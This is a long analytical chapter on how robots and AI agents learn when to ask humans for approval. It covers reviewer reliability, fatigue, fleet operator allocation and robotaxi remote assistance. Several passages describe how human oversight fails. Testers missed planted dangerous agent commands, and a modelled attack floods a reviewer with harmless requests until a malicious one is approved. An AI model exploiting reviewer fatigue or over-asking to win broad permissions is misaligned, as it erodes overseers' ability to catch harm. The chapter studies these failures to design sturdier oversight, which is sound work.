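Trust varies so much that two people can watch the same robot and reach opposite conclusions. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) asked 51 people to supervise a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 km across, as reported in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them closer together to detect survivors more reliably, and they also had to do subtraction problems. They reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. The researchers then fitted equations that allowed trust to respond differently to good and bad performance.

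They sorted the participants into three groups. The trust of 59.2 per cent, whom they called ambivalent, rose and fell at roughly similar speeds. Another 32.6 per cent were pessimistic, quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8.2 per cent were optimistic, with the reverse pattern. (These shares match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, not 51.)

Suppose, for illustration, that a pessimist's trust rises by 1 point after a success and falls by 10 after a failure. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten will slowly lose that person's trust. If an optimist's trust instead rises by 10 after a success and falls by 1 after a failure, even a robot that succeeds one time in ten will slowly gain it. However, Williams and colleagues measured reported trust and did not ask anyone to approve or reject an action.

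### What one approval is worth

Call an action *sound* if the robot can carry it out safely in the situation at hand. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an action is sound after a person says yes:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{yes})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}\times\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{unsound})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly one approval counts as evidence. If it equals 1, the approval provides no evidence. If the robot proposes the same action again and the person judges it afresh, each new approval multiplies the odds by the same ratio.

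Suppose the odds that the robot's actions are sound start even. A careful reviewer approves 98 per cent of sound actions and 20 per cent of unsound ones, so each approval multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.20 = 4.9. Two approvals raise them to 24 to 1. A lax reviewer approves the same share of sound actions but 90 per cent of unsound ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds by only 1.09, and it takes 28 approvals to reach 10 to 1.

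In the single-action example, 16 straight approvals were enough to make supervision look better than asking. If the lax reviewer gave those approvals, they raise the odds that the action is sound to about 3.9 to 1, which still leaves about a one in five chance that it is unsound.

A refusal is stronger evidence than an approval. The lax reviewer rejects 2 per cent of sound actions and 10 per cent of unsound ones, so one refusal divides the odds by 5 and cancels about 19 approvals. The counting rule weights approvals and refusals equally, which is right for predicting what the person will do next but wrong for estimating what the robot can do.

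The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent, which is not true when the reviewer lacks information. Suppose that about 92 per cent of reviewers cannot see a certain danger and treat the unsound action exactly like a sound one, while the rest always refuse it. The first approval again multiplies the odds by 1.09. But it also shows that this reviewer cannot see the danger, so further approvals from the same person don't change the odds, which are still 1.09 to 1 after 28 approvals.

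### Why the robot cannot tell which reviewer it has

A robot could allow for a lax reviewer if it could recognise one, but approvals alone don't provide enough information. Let $s$ be the share of the robot's proposals that are sound, $a$ the reviewer's approval rate for sound proposals, and $b$ the rate for unsound ones. The robot sees only the overall approval rate:

$$s\,a+(1-s)\,b$$

If 90 per cent of the CAS's proposals are sound, the careful reviewer approves 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 90.2 per cent of them. The lax reviewer also approves 90.2 per cent if only 2.5 per cent of the proposals are sound. More data would not distinguish the two cases, because it would only make the estimate of the approval rate more precise. In both cases the CAS would arrive at the same feedback profile and make the same plans.

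To separate the two, the robot needs some cases in which it has another way of finding out whether the proposal was sound.

### How often people catch a bad proposal

Researchers have collected such cases for AI agents, programs that do tasks like sending email or running commands on a computer. Many of these agents ask for permission before acting, as a robot does under verified autonomy.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

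The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. *Auto mode*, an automated check that replaces most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and did not report how often the check blocks harmless commands by mistake. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them less careful. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation requests wear people down, but points out that auto mode still misses 11 per cent of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation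 of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found better judgement among people who did not work in software. Its 113 participants supervised an agent that attempted 18 actions over a simulated day. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They approved 94.1 per cent of the required actions and 40.3 per cent of the overreaching ones.

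Approval rates varied widely by action. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Using these rates in Bayes' rule makes the same group look lax about phone calls and careful about public posts.

| Reviewer | Approves sound actions | Approves unsound ones | Likelihood ratio | Approvals to reach 10:1 |
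|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (invented) | 98% | 20% | 4.9 | 2 |
| Lax (invented) | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 28 |
| Yan, all overreach | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 | 3 |
| Yan, public post | 94.1% | 20.6% | 4.6 | 2 |
| Yan, airport call | 94.1% | 88.2% | 1.07 | 36 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 97% | 86.4% | 1.12 | 20 |
| Anthropic, early in session | 97% | 83% | 1.17 | 15 |
| Anthropic, after 50 prompts | 97% | 95% | 1.02 | 111 |

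The Anthropic rows are rough because they combine data from two groups. Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97 per cent of all permission prompts, while the figures in the next column come from the testers. In Yan's study, "unsound" means unauthorised, so the results show whether people notice an agent exceeding its task, not whether they can predict failure.

Neither study involved a robot. A driver can watch the manoeuvre as it happens and could be hurt if it goes wrong, so a driver may catch more errors than a tester who reads a line of code. A remote operator who answers requests at no personal risk is more like the testers.

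People differ in how carefully they say they check an agent's requests before approving them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. More than three quarters said they checked more carefully when a request was to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. One interviewee, three hours from a deadline, had stopped reading requests altogether.

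These answers are self-reports from volunteers, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the 33.6 per cent is too low. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. A CAS does treat repeated approval as a stable preference when it estimates the feedback profile.

### Permissions given to stop the questions

A CAS also asks for lasting permissions during gated exploration, and people may think harder about these than about routine requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Approving a plan, like letting a CAS overtake unsupervised in daylight, is a larger decision that comes up less often. But the comparison is loose, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different program.

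The same users also grant lasting permissions freely. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some of these commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow arbitrary code. A robot that asks too often may likewise get permanent approval from an owner who just wants it to stop asking, and level-safety would still hold because the owner agreed.

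### When more questions make oversight worse

A supervisor's fatigue can make a robot seem to improve when it has not. Suppose that 30 per cent of a robot's proposals are dangerous and that its supervisor behaves like the people in the Anthropic rows. Early in a session, the supervisor approves 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.83 = 92.8 per cent of the proposals. After 50 requests, the supervisor approves 96.4 per cent. In the single-action example, which assumes that people override as rarely as they refuse, the robot stops asking for approval and acts under supervision once the approval rate passes 94.1 per cent. The supervisor's fatigue would therefore move the robot to a higher level of autonomy.

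In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled this problem for a guard program that decides which of an AI agent's actions to send to a human. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Each further review lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge.

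| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that sends too few actions for review lets dangerous ones through, but one that sends too many leaves the reviewer worn out when a dangerous one arrives. An attacker could exploit this fatigue. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless requests were enough to give a malicious one a 40 per cent chance of approval. A robot with an overcautious starting profile could wear out its supervisor in the same way, even without an attacker.

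The result comes from a model, not a trial with people, and Turan says it follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer does better than Anthropic's testers, catching 20 per cent of dangerous actions even at its most tired, whereas they averaged 13.6 per cent. But it never recovers, while a real supervisor can take a break.

Turan also found that reviewers disagree about which actions are dangerous. Three language models, each playing a different kind of reviewer, labelled the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The agreement score for all three was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these models did.

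A CAS stops asking once it can predict the supervisor's answer, which saves the supervisor's attention for harder cases. However, it asks most often early on, as the simulated campus delivery robot did, and it bases its early permissions on approvals from that period.

### How to get better evidence from people

A competence-aware system (CAS) doesn't learn from whether its actions succeed, so designers would need a separate record of outcomes to check the human's judgement. If a supervisor approves every attempt to open a certain door and the robot fails half the time, the approvals are poor evidence that it can open that door reliably.

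It takes many runs to show that a disaster is rare. The robot in the earlier example should ask whenever the chance of a collision is above about 0.4 per cent, and it would need about 730 runs without a collision to be 95 per cent confident that the chance is lower. A bad decision can also turn out well by luck. If there is an oncoming vehicle one time in five, a car that pulls out without a view of the road avoids a collision four times in five. And when the driver overrides the car, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded.

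Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest testing reviewers by occasionally inserting a materially wrong proposal and blocking it before it takes effect. The share of these proposals that a reviewer rejects estimates their catch rate. A few such tests would distinguish the careful invented reviewer from the lax one, which no number of ordinary approvals can do. If designers plant five bad proposals and call a reviewer lax for approving three or more, they will misjudge the lax reviewer less than 1 per cent of the time and the careful one about 6 per cent of the time.

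A delivery robot could safely plant a bad proposal, such as asking to cross in front of a bus, while its wheels stay locked. Planting a bad manoeuvre in a moving car under supervision would be reckless, so those tests belong in a simulator, though people may behave differently there. The robot must also keep planted proposals out of its ordinary record, or it will learn from them as if they were real. Designers can plant only dangers they have foreseen. Hsu and colleagues present the idea in a working draft and have not yet tested it.

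The same draft would have institutions log how long people take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. If the log shows that people approve automatically, the institution would have to classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply. In a CAS, this rule would stop designers from counting an action as verified when the person approves it without looking. However, approval time is an imperfect sign of care. A driver who has been watching the road can properly approve an action in half a second, and someone who knows about the timer can wait five seconds without reading anything.

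**The robot can weight each reviewer's approvals by measured accuracy.** Once planted tests have provided estimates of $a$ and $b$, it can use the likelihood ratio instead of a simple count. It would then need 28 approvals from one person but only two from another for the same evidence. But Yan's participants were careful about some actions and lax about others, and Anthropic's testers got worse as they went on, so a single score per person would be misleading. Scoring each person separately for every type of action and every hour of a shift would require a great many tests.

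The weights should also apply only to the estimate of the robot's ability. A refusal from a poor judge is weak evidence that the robot would fail, but the robot must still obey it. Designers could keep the feedback profile to predict people's responses and add a second, weighted record to decide when the robot may ask for more autonomy.

Standard criteria, which Basich and colleagues recommend, could reduce objections unrelated to safety, but only if people commit to them beforehand. Yan had 35 participants set advance rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that had set no rules. Overall, the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20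 percentage points lower than in the other group, yet they felt no less in control. Yan assigned people to groups at random at first but later recruited only for the group with rules, so part of the difference may come from who joined late.

Basich and colleagues expect feedback to settle as people get to know the robot, but settled feedback can still be wrong. If a reviewer consistently approves 95 per cent of dangerous proposals, a CAS will converge on that reviewer's standards. People also learn about a robot's limits mainly by seeing it fail, and a fairly reliable robot seldom fails. Their supervision may also loosen over months of use.

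The supervisor in the Amherst simulation who at first understood the car poorly soon became perfectly consistent. Anthropic's testers changed in the opposite direction within a single session. Williams and colleagues also had trouble predicting some people's trust from how those people had behaved earlier. For the pessimists and optimists, equations fitted to the whole group had a smaller worst-case error than equations fitted to each individual's first session. The researchers attribute this to people who responded differently in the second session, after a 30-second rest.

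## Sharing a few human operators among many robots

A company with hundreds of delivery robots cannot give each one its own supervisor. The robots share a pool of remote operators, who differ in skill, get tired and may already be helping another robot. A robot's best level of autonomy therefore depends on who is available. At a blocked junction, for example, a robot may do best to ask for help if an expert is free, but to take another road if the only free operator is a novice with a poor connection.

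The original CAS cannot make this distinction, because it has a single feedback profile for everyone.

### Putting the operators into the state

Mahmud and colleagues call their extension a *contextual competence-aware system*, or CoCAS. It adds two kinds of information to the planner's state. *Operator states* describe each person, for example as tired, busy or on an unstable connection. *Context* covers things that affect everyone, such as the weather and how many other vehicles want help. With $N$ operators, the added part of the state is

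$$s_H = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N, \theta_c)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the state of operator $i$ and $\theta_c$ is the context. The feedback profile, the human cost and the human transition function all depend on $s_H$, so the planner can expect different answers, costs and driving from different people.

Operators also change while the robot works. The *operator-state transition function*, $T_H$, gives the probability of each next operator state, and the planner multiplies it by the transition function for the chosen level, $T_l$:

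$$\bar T = T_l(s, a, s' \mid s_H)\; T_H(s_H' \mid s_H, s, a, l)$$

In the earlier planning example, a supervised car had a 0.6 chance of moving forward. If its operator has a 0.25 chance of becoming busy during the move, the chance that the car moves forward and still has a free operator is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. A planner with this information can send the car through a hard junction early, before its operator is likely to be called away. The robot's actions can also affect the operators. For example, entering a hazardous area might trigger an alert that brings an operator to the screen.

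The drawback is the size of the state space, since ten operators with three possible states each have 59,049 joint states, before counting any context. With CoCAS, designers also can't assume that a human can always rescue the robot, because a busy operator may refuse a request to take over, so they need a safe stop as well.

### Inferring that an operator is tired

CoCAS assumes that every operator's state is available to the planner. This is reasonable for states that dispatch software can record, such as "busy" or "unstable connection", but much less so for fatigue, which may not show on a dispatcher's screen.

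Costen, Rigter and colleagues, in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, treat these states as hidden. Their model, SO-SAS, chooses who controls the robot at each step and infers each operator's condition from the results. In their main example, a drone must take a good photo at each of four places. An alert human succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a tired one 30 per cent and the autopilot 60 per cent.

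Suppose the planner is 90 per cent sure that the human is alert. Assuming the human doesn't tire further, Bayes' rule lowers this probability to 56 per cent after one bad photo and 16 per cent after a second. If the planner considers only the next photo, the human is the better choice when the probability is above 50 per cent, so the planner switches to the autopilot after the second bad photo.

In simulation, this planner used less petrol than one that assumed the human tired after a fixed number of tasks. The advantage was large when the human tired sooner than expected. However, this kind of inference needs visible failures, and two bad decisions about crossing a junction could do far more harm than two bad photos.

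SO-SAS gives full control to one operator or another, and it also has no approval or supervision. Each operator, including the robot, follows a policy worked out in advance.

### The icy path

Mahmud and colleagues use a small example to compare the three models. A robot can go to a destination worth 100 or to one worth 10. To reach the better destination, it must cross ice without slipping into the water. An expert operator can steer it across, but an apprentice can't, and the robot can't cross alone. On each trip, the available operator is equally likely to be an expert or an apprentice.

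| Model | With an expert | With an apprentice | Average reward before human costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CAS | Safe route, 10 | Safe route, 10 | 10 |
| SO-SAS | Ice, 100, with an early handover | Safe route, 10 | 55 |
| CoCAS | Ice, 100, with less human help | Safe route, 10 | 55 |

The original CAS models one operator who succeeds on ice about half the time, so it always avoids the ice if the penalty for falling in is above 80. At even odds, crossing is worth 50 minus half the penalty, while avoiding the ice is worth 10.

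In this comparison, SO-SAS can observe the operator's state, including which operator it has. But it computes the robot's own policy as if the robot were alone, and a robot alone would head for the safe destination. To reach the better destination, SO-SAS must hand control to the expert before the two routes separate, so the expert drives farther than necessary. CoCAS plans the robot's movements and the expert's help together, so the robot can take a route that needs less of the expert's time.

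### What the experiments found

Mahmud and colleagues tested CoCAS on a version of the drone task in which the operator also helps other drones and may be available, partly available or busy. They gave every model accurate information about the operator for this comparison.

| Model | Mission reward | Human cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control only | 262.5 | 240.8 | 21.7 |
| SO-SAS | 285.8 | 178.4 | 107.4 |
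| Original CAS | 260.0 | 143.7 | 116.0 |
| SO-SAS with human costs added | 227.8 | 52.4 | 174.9 |
| CoCAS | 212.6 | 24.4 | 188.2 |

CoCAS had the best total because it used very little human time, even though its mission reward was lower than the original system's. The ranking therefore depends on the price of an operator's time. If that price were less than about half as high, the SO-SAS policy in the table would have beaten the CoCAS one, although CoCAS would then have planned differently. Most of the improvement over plain SO-SAS came from counting human costs at all, and moving from there to CoCAS added about 8 per cent.

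When the systems had to learn about the operator, CoCAS became level-optimal everywhere, while the original CAS stopped at 78 per cent.

The other test used a simulated delivery vehicle with two remote operators. The local operator had a reliable connection but was more likely to be busy when demand was high. The global operator was always available, but their connection switched between stable and unstable with a probability of 0.25 at each step. On a stable connection, the global operator answered requests correctly with a consistency of 0.8 and could do some of the driving. On an unstable one, they could only answer requests, with a consistency of 0.7.

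CoCAS had the lowest average cost on all eight routes, between 1 and 19 per cent below the original CAS. During learning, the original system queried the operators about twice as often as CoCAS. It became level-optimal when the weather and time of day stayed fixed, but its level-optimality fell as low as 70 per cent when they varied. All the operators were simulated, and the planner had perfect information about their states, so these results are an upper limit on what to expect from a fleet.

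The guarantee that CoCAS converges to level-optimality has the same gap as the original proof, because the robot again stops exploring once it has learned the feedback profile. The guarantee also requires an unlimited number of feedback signals for every combination of situation and operator state, but some combinations, such as a tired expert with a bad connection helping a robot in snow, may almost never occur.

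### Which robot gets help first

CoCAS plans for one vehicle and treats the rest of the fleet as background demand. Mahmud and colleagues leave the question of how to match operators with vehicles for future work.

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, tackled that problem for robots that share one neural network and learn from human corrections. Their method gives each robot a priority score and repeats these steps:

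1. Anyone already helping a robot stays for a minimum time, so that people don't keep jumping between robots.
2. Each free person goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score.
3. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.

The best version sent help first to stuck robots, then to robots that were unsure what to do, then to those at risk of getting stuck. Hoque and colleagues judged it by *return on human effort*, which is the fleet's total reward divided by the human time spent, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, it scored up to 8.8 times as high as other methods on this measure. With four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small.

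At first, this version leaves stuck robots where they are so that people can spend their time teaching the others. That makes sense for a simulated humanoid that has fallen over, but not for a taxi blocking a junction. The method also assumes that supervisors are identical, immediately understand every situation, switch between robots without delay and never lose their connection.

Later work drops some of these assumptions. *IIFL* (2023) learns from supervisors who handle the same situation in different ways. *Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi et al., 2025) accounts for unreliable connections and avoids collecting the same lesson from many robots. In simulations with 100 robots, its method raised the return on human effort by up to 3.37 times. In *FlyKites* (2025), an operator can help a robot only if a chain of other robots keeps the two connected for long enough, so helping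 one robot can occupy several others.

*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) presents a method for choosing which operator should help when a robot fails. The method scores each operator on ability, past speed and share of the recent work, and gives past speed more weight when the failure is urgent. A slower operator can therefore get a task if the faster one has done most of the recent work. In a test, twenty people working in pairs solved Sudoku puzzles while helping a nursing robot. Compared with random assignment, the method cut the robot's total wait for fixes from 313 to 258 seconds and raised the share of failures fixed in time from 69 to 85 per cent. Puzzle-solving speed did not change. Random assignment is easy to beat, though, because it can give a remote operator a task that requires lifting a box by hand.

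Robots can also bid for the operator's help. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024), each robot bids the expected gain from the human's help. The bid includes a bonus for help that would reveal how skilled the human is, because the whole fleet can use that information. With four robots, the average reward was −132, compared with −200 for a method that treated the human's skill as known. But each robot had two minutes to compute its bid, which is far too long in traffic.

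Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that no priority score or bid based only on one robot's situation is always optimal. They studied software agents that can search for missing information or ask a shared human. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75 per cent chance of finding the answer itself, while task B's agent has only a 10 per cent chance. If these are the only tasks, the human should answer A first. If a third task that only the human can resolve joins the queue, the human should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the human free for the third task.

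Their remedy adds a penalty for the delay that each pair of tasks causes by sharing the human. Compared with a policy that ignored this delay, it saved an average of 2.3 per cent with four tasks and 12.1 per cent with 48. When only a human can help and the waiting agents have nothing else to do, the extra calculation is unnecessary, and the best rule is to serve the agent whose delay does the most harm. Those conditions fit stranded taxis fairly well, but not robots that might still free themselves.

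### How waits grow

No allocation rule can make up for too few operators. Suppose each vehicle makes an average of one request per hour, each request takes an average of 3 minutes, and five operators share one queue. Requests arrive independently at random, their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and vehicles wait their turn. Together, the operators can handle 100 requests an hour.

The standard Erlang C formula gives the average wait, $W$:

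$$W = \frac{mP}{c-A}, \qquad P = \frac{\dfrac{A^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{A^k}{k!} + \dfrac{A^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-A}}$$

Here $c$ is the number of operators, $m$ the average length of a request, $A$ the average number of operators needed at once, and $P$ the chance of having to wait.

| Vehicles | Share of operators' time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 21 seconds |
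| 80 | 80% | 1.7 minutes |
| 90 | 90% | 4.6 minutes |
| 95 | 95% | 10.5 minutes |
| 98 | 98% | 28.5 minutes |

Going from 80 to 98 vehicles increases the workload by less than a quarter but makes the wait 17 times as long. A larger pool of operators shortens the wait. With 20 operators and 360 vehicles, the operators are also busy 90 per cent of the time, but the average wait is only 50 seconds.

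These figures assume that vehicles need help independently of one another. A power cut that turns off the traffic lights could make all 80 vehicles ask at once. If every request took exactly 3 minutes, the average wait would be 22.5 minutes and the last vehicles would wait 45. Vehicles that get help return to the road and make new requests at the usual rate, so the backlog would take about an hour and a half to clear. Yet these 80 extra requests would add only 4 per cent to the day's total, so a manager who staffed for the daily average would not anticipate the delays.

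If the lights stayed off and each moving vehicle needed help every 15 minutes, the queue would never clear, and about 55 of the 80 vehicles would be stationary at any moment. A larger pool doesn't protect against this if the whole fleet runs the same software and meets the same problem.

### Putting the wait into the cost of asking

A planner that assigns a fixed cost to asking for help will keep asking no matter how long the queue gets, so that cost should include the expected wait. In a CAS, the expected wait is part of the cost of autonomy, $\mu$, which designers can update as the queue changes.

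In the single-action example, asking for approval that is certain to come has a total cost of 3. Suppose each minute of waiting adds 1 and the robot could instead take a detour with a cost of 6. The robot should ask if the expected wait is under 3 minutes and take the detour if the wait is longer. With the five operators above, a robot in a fleet of 80 would ask, and one in a fleet of 90 would take the detour.

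The request also delays everyone behind it. CoCAS can include this delay in the human cost, $\rho$, and in the delivery experiment $\rho$ for the local operator's time increased as demand rose. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) also accounts for staff time, subtracting the time hospital staff spend loading the robot and receiving its deliveries from the time they save by not carrying things themselves.

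Factoring the wait for an operator into the robot's decision to ask for help is dangerous if the robot is also allowed to act alone. In the earlier collision example, a wait of 28.5 minutes raises the risk at which the robot should ask from about 0.4 to about 6 per cent, so the robot would take its greatest risks when the operators were busiest. The queue should influence whether the robot asks, waits somewhere safe or takes another route, but it should never add a level to the autonomy profile.

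A vehicle can also shorten its wait by asking earlier. Wang and colleagues found that an agent with other useful work to do may be better off asking at once, then withdrawing the question if it finds the answer. A taxi could send its request when it first detects a blocked lane ahead and cancel it if the lane clears. In one of their examples, allowing withdrawal lowered the total cost only from 3.60 to 3.55, while the chance that the human had to answer rose from 50 to 75 per cent. If a fleet's operators are already almost fully busy, the longer queue could easily outweigh that small gain.

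## How robotaxi and delivery fleets use remote assistance

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks already share a small remote staff among many vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the robotaxi company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by the end of November. The agent count dates from February, so it can't be used to calculate a ratio for the larger fleet.

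Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and the driverless truck company Aurora. All seven replied. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares remote assistance to the work of a dispatcher who advises a human truck driver. Waymo's reply rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because they follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents see a car only when it sends a request. The companies were writing to a critic and knew that their letters might be published, so they gave much more detail about how remote assistance is meant to work than about how well it works.

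### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a hotel and finds traffic cones across the lane where it planned to pick up a passenger. The details vary by company, but a typical request goes like this:

1. The car recognises that the scene is unusual. It stops or slows down, and its own software stays in control.
2. It sends a request with camera views and other information about the scene. At Motional, it also sends a proposed plan.
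3. Software assigns the request to a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must hold a certificate for that type of request.
4. The agent answers a question, approves the car's plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around the blocked area.
5. The car checks the answer against what its sensors detect at that moment. It can accept the suggestion, delay it or reject it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

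The last check matters because the scene can change while the agent is thinking. Waymo gives the example of a car that didn't immediately take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, and moved once the road was clear.

If the remote agent cannot solve the problem, a Motional car stays stopped and the company may send someone to it. An Aurora truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Engineers call the result a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable state, usually a stop, where the vehicle poses as little danger as possible.

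Waymo's cars also send requests when they could confidently continue without help, and the company says the car usually resolves its own question before an agent replies. Waymo therefore argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. That argument is fair for requests, but it doesn't apply to the share of sessions in which human input changed the car's plan, a figure Markey also asked for and Waymo also withheld.

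### Assistance, driving, passenger support and crash response

Remote staff do several different jobs, and some people do more than one of them.

In **remote assistance**, a human agent advises the vehicle by supplying information, approving a plan or suggesting a path, while the vehicle does all the steering, braking and accelerating.

**Remote driving** means a distant person does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time. Of the seven companies, only Tesla says its staff may do this. A Tesla operator first tries other commands, such as changing the destination, rebooting a system or nudging the car forwards or backwards. If those fail, the operator may take direct control to move a car stuck in a bad position. Tesla's software caps the speed at 10 mph.

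**Passenger support** covers riders' questions and problems. Tesla's operators can talk to riders through two-way audio. Motional separates this work from driving advice, at least technically, since its agents cannot access cameras or microphones inside the cabin.

A separate team at Waymo, based entirely in the United States, responds to crashes. Its members speak to the police and the rider, collect data for regulators and arrange towing.

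The boundary between assistance and driving is less clear than these definitions imply. Waymo has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, and in February it said nobody had ever used the tool outside training. But the agent decides when the car moves and at which angle, which is much closer to driving than telling the car that a road is closed. In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its programme. The auditors assessed, among other things, whether the agents' activities met an industry definition of remote assistance, and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed industry guidance.

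### What the seven companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, combines the letters with follow-up answers on *latency*, the time a message takes to travel between vehicle and agent. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get human help. The last column of the table lists what else they left out.

| Company | Remote driving | Where remote staff work | One-way latency (milliseconds) | Also left out |
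|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | Not given | Staff numbers, internal policies |
| May Mobility | None | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140; 500 at worst | Staff numbers, incidents, internal policies |
| Motional | None | Las Vegas | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Staff numbers, internal policies |
| Nuro | None | United States | 200 | Exact sites, staff numbers, internal policies |
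| Tesla | Last resort, up to 10 mph | Austin, Texas; Palo Alto, California | Not given | Staff numbers, incidents, internal policies |
| Waymo | None, but has the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Incident logs, operator-to-vehicle ratio, internal policies |
| Zoox | None | Several US centres | 333 at worst | Exact sites, staff numbers, internal policies |

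Waymo's staffing figures put a rough limit on how much help its cars can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and in February the fleet was giving about 400,000 rides a week. That allows at most 106 seconds of human time per ride. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents were busy half the time, a ride would involve nearly two requests on average. If they were busy 5 per cent of the time, there would be about one request for every six rides. The figures therefore rule out a human watching each car throughout its trip, but they are consistent with either frequent or occasional help. Determining which is correct would require data that the companies withheld.

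#### Latency

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 65 mph covers 8.7 metres in that time, so the remote driver would see it well behind its actual position. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it covers 1.3 metres, which is a good reason for the speed cap. Tesla writes in its description of its safeguards that the car must be stationary before an operator begins direct control, but elsewhere in the same letter it gives a limit of 2 mph.

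The danger of delay is harder to establish when remote agents give advice. Waymo says that a complete exchange, including the time the agent spends looking at the scene, takes seconds. Routing it through the Philippines adds about 200 milliseconds to the round trip, or 4 per cent of a five-second exchange. This added delay does not matter if the car is stationary. If the car is moving or the scene is changing, the agent's thinking time makes the answer far more out of date than the network delay does. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

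The companies therefore rely mainly on the vehicle to catch outdated or mistaken answers before it acts on them. All seven say their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, though a Waymo car has illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

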